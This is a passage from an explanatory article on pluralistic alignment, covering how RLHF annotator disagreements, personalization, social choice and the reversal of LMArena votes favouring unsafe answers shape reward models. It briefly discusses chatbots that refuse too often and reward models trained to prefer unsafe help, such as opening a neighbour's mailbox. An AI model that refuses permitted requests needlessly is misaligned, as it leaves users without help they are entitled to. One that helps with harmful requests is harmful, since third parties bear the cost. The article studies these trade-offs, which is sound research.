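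| Distributional pluralism | Gives each answer as often as a population does | The annotators represent that population, and few of their choices are noise |
| Personalization | Follows the user's own preferences | Each person's choices are stable |
| Social choice | Gives everyone the answer that a voting rule selects | The annotators have some right to decide for others |

Overton pluralism takes its name from the Overton window, the range of views a society considers acceptable. Only four of the 29 works that met Wu and Bodhwani's stricter criteria pursued it, and none of the four tested it for particular countries or subgroups. A good test measures both the share of supported positions that a chatbot presents and the share of its presented positions that have support, because a chatbot scored only on the first could improve its score by inventing opinions. If people support four positions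 on an issue and a chatbot presents five, including three of those four, it covers 75% of the supported positions, but only 60% of the positions it presents have support.

Wang, Lin and colleagues give a recent example of steerable pluralism in *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences* (2026). They wrote dilemmas with answers from opposite sides, such as a cautious one and a risky one, and trained a single model on both sides together, with a prompt stating which side to take. A small Qwen model trained on only one side chose correctly 85% of the time when the prompt asked for that side. When the prompt asked for the other side, accuracy was 35%, down from 64% before training. Paired training gave 88% and 82%. Ordinary training on both sides gave 85% and 74%, so most of the benefit comes from including both. But these labels came with a known value, whereas HH-RLHF and LMArena record only which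 response won.

When a steerable model is told to answer for a group, its answers also have to move closer to those of the group's real members. Wu and Bodhwani recommend measuring how far apart the two sets of answers are with and without that instruction. They would include questions on which groups agree, since a model that answers these differently for each group has learned a stereotype.

An overall score can hide a failure of distributional pluralism. In Wu and Bodhwani's example, 80% of one group and 20% of another, equally large group prefer option A. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences still predicts the correct overall figure of 50%. Matching the distribution of labels also reproduces their noise. If everyone prefers the refusal but a fifth of votes are coin flips, the labels split 90–10, and a chatbot that matches them will give one user in ten an answer nobody wanted.

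Dong and colleagues compared eight personalization methods on three datasets, two of them synthetic. In Personal-LLM, one of the synthetic datasets, training a separate reward model for each user preserved the minority user's preferences, which a single model for everyone failed to capture. A method that shares information between users was more accurate on average but only partly preserved that user's preferences. On the two synthetic datasets, personalizing also lowered performance on safety and reasoning benchmarks, by as much as 20%. Benchmark performance hardly changed on the third dataset, where five real annotators compared summaries of Reddit posts, but these annotators mostly agreed, so personalization could not help much.

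A separate model for each person needs a lot of data. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes an approach that needs less, low-rank reward modeling, which learns a few shared scoring rules and represents each annotator as a set of weights on them. One rule might reward caution and another directness. But the method learns whichever rules best predict the annotators' choices, so one could just as well represent a habit of clicking on the first response. Wu and Bodhwani advise checking any interpretation of the rules with people.

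Developers can also decide which differences to personalize. Movva and colleagues personalized the choice between paragraphs and lists because getting the format wrong does little harm, while catering to political views seemed riskier. With 16 conversations from an annotator, adjusting for this one preference improved predictions of that person's other choices only slightly, by about 1.1 points of AUC, but the developer knows exactly what has changed.

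Social choice methods require someone to decide explicitly how much influence each group gets. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* describes "jury learning," in which a model predicts every annotator's label and the developer chooses which groups decide and in what proportions. In Collective Constitutional AI, a group of people chosen to represent the public selects the principles that a language model applies. Either method can give a minority more influence than pooling does.

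### Whose preferences should count

A developer doesn't have to follow a preference just because it is real, since people can sincerely want a chatbot to do something it shouldn't. Relabeling can show that LMArena users and HH-RLHF workers disagree about the mailbox, but not whether a chatbot should explain how to open it.

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, the philosopher Steve Coyne argues that what designers should do about a disagreement depends on the annotators' role. If annotators are there to extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, the designers can overrule them freely. OpenAI described InstructGPT this way in 2022, saying that it was aligning the model to its researchers' preferences. If annotators instead provide evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks, designers should take the labels seriously but can reject them if they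 have better evidence. Coyne puts HH-RLHF in this category because Anthropic let its workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves.

In the third role, annotators have authority, so their choice gives the developer a reason to act even if the developer thinks they chose badly. Coyne argues that annotators can have this authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the public and the developer has agreed to be bound by their choices. Neither condition holds for LMArena's visitors or for the small group who produced most of HH-RLHF.

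On this account, LMArena votes are good evidence of what its visitors like. A company can learn from them that refusals annoy people, and perhaps that its chatbot refuses too often. It need not conclude that the chatbot should help people open their neighbors' mailboxes, because the neighbors also have a stake in the answer and don't get a vote.

Confusing these roles can undermine a project. If a company wants to know what the public finds offensive, removing annotators who disagree with its researchers discards opinions it needs. If it wants annotators to apply its policy, their disagreements are mostly mistakes and a majority vote is reasonable. Coyne recommends splitting the task and choosing a role for each part. For example, a developer could leave tone to users, ask experts about medical accuracy and write its own policy on dangerous requests.

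### Overriding LMArena's voters

Movva and colleagues tried overriding annotators. They selected up to 1,000 LMArena pairs that most clearly paired a refusal with an unsafe answer. Voters had usually chosen the unsafe answer, so the researchers reversed the labels and trained a new reward model. Its accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (random guessing would score 25%). Accuracy on the other parts, including math and following instructions, stayed within the original model's margin of error.

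A fairly small change fixed much of the problem, though the new model still fails more than half of the safety tests. The higher score doesn't show that the original votes were mistakes, because the reversed labels and the benchmark both favor refusing. It shows that the model learned to favor refusing, and that policy has to be justified separately.

LMArena asks visitors which answer they prefer, and those visitors never agreed to set safety rules for everyone else. A developer that trains on their votes unchanged is still making a choice about safety, because it is letting whoever visits the site decide. If the developer writes a policy instead, outsiders can at least read and criticize it.

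The main objection is that reversing labels makes this choice look like routine data cleaning. The altered dataset contains 1,000 votes that nobody cast, and later users may mistake them for people's preferences. Coyne warns of "responsibility laundering," in which a company presents its system as reflecting other people's judgments while keeping most of the control. Money is also at stake. When Movva and colleagues reversed such votes in LMArena's ratings, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell five places.

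A stated policy doesn't settle every case either. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who feels tired and has trouble concentrating. An annotator who puts accuracy first will prefer a list of possible illnesses, one who wants to reduce anxiety will prefer reassurance, and one who trusts experts will prefer "see a doctor." All three principles are reasonable, and the choice depends on how the annotator ranks them. The researchers call this freedom "discretion" and warn of "alignment-washing," in which a process gives a false impression of ethical compliance.

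Buyl and colleagues measured discretion in HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF by checking which response each principle in a list favored. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) summarizes their main result, which is that in much of the data the principles conflict or none clearly applies. Annotators sometimes went against the principles even when all the relevant ones agreed. Buyl and colleagues call such choices arbitrary, which seems too harsh for HH-RLHF, since its workers were free to decide what "harmless" meant.

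Developers' own documents can leave the same gap. Buyl and colleagues quote Anthropic's explanation of how it used a written constitution to train its chatbot Claude. The model used one principle at a time and didn't apply all of them to every response. This leaves open which principle should prevail when two conflict.

The case for overriding the voters seems stronger, as long as the developer does it openly. It could keep the original votes, mark every reversed label with the rule behind it, and say who wrote the rule. Alternatively, it could leave the disputed pairs out of training, which wouldn't require inventing votes. The developer should also report how well the new model predicts the unaltered LMArena votes. Accuracy can be expected to fall on requests the policy covers, but a fall on other requests would mean that the reversed labels had changed more than the developer intended.
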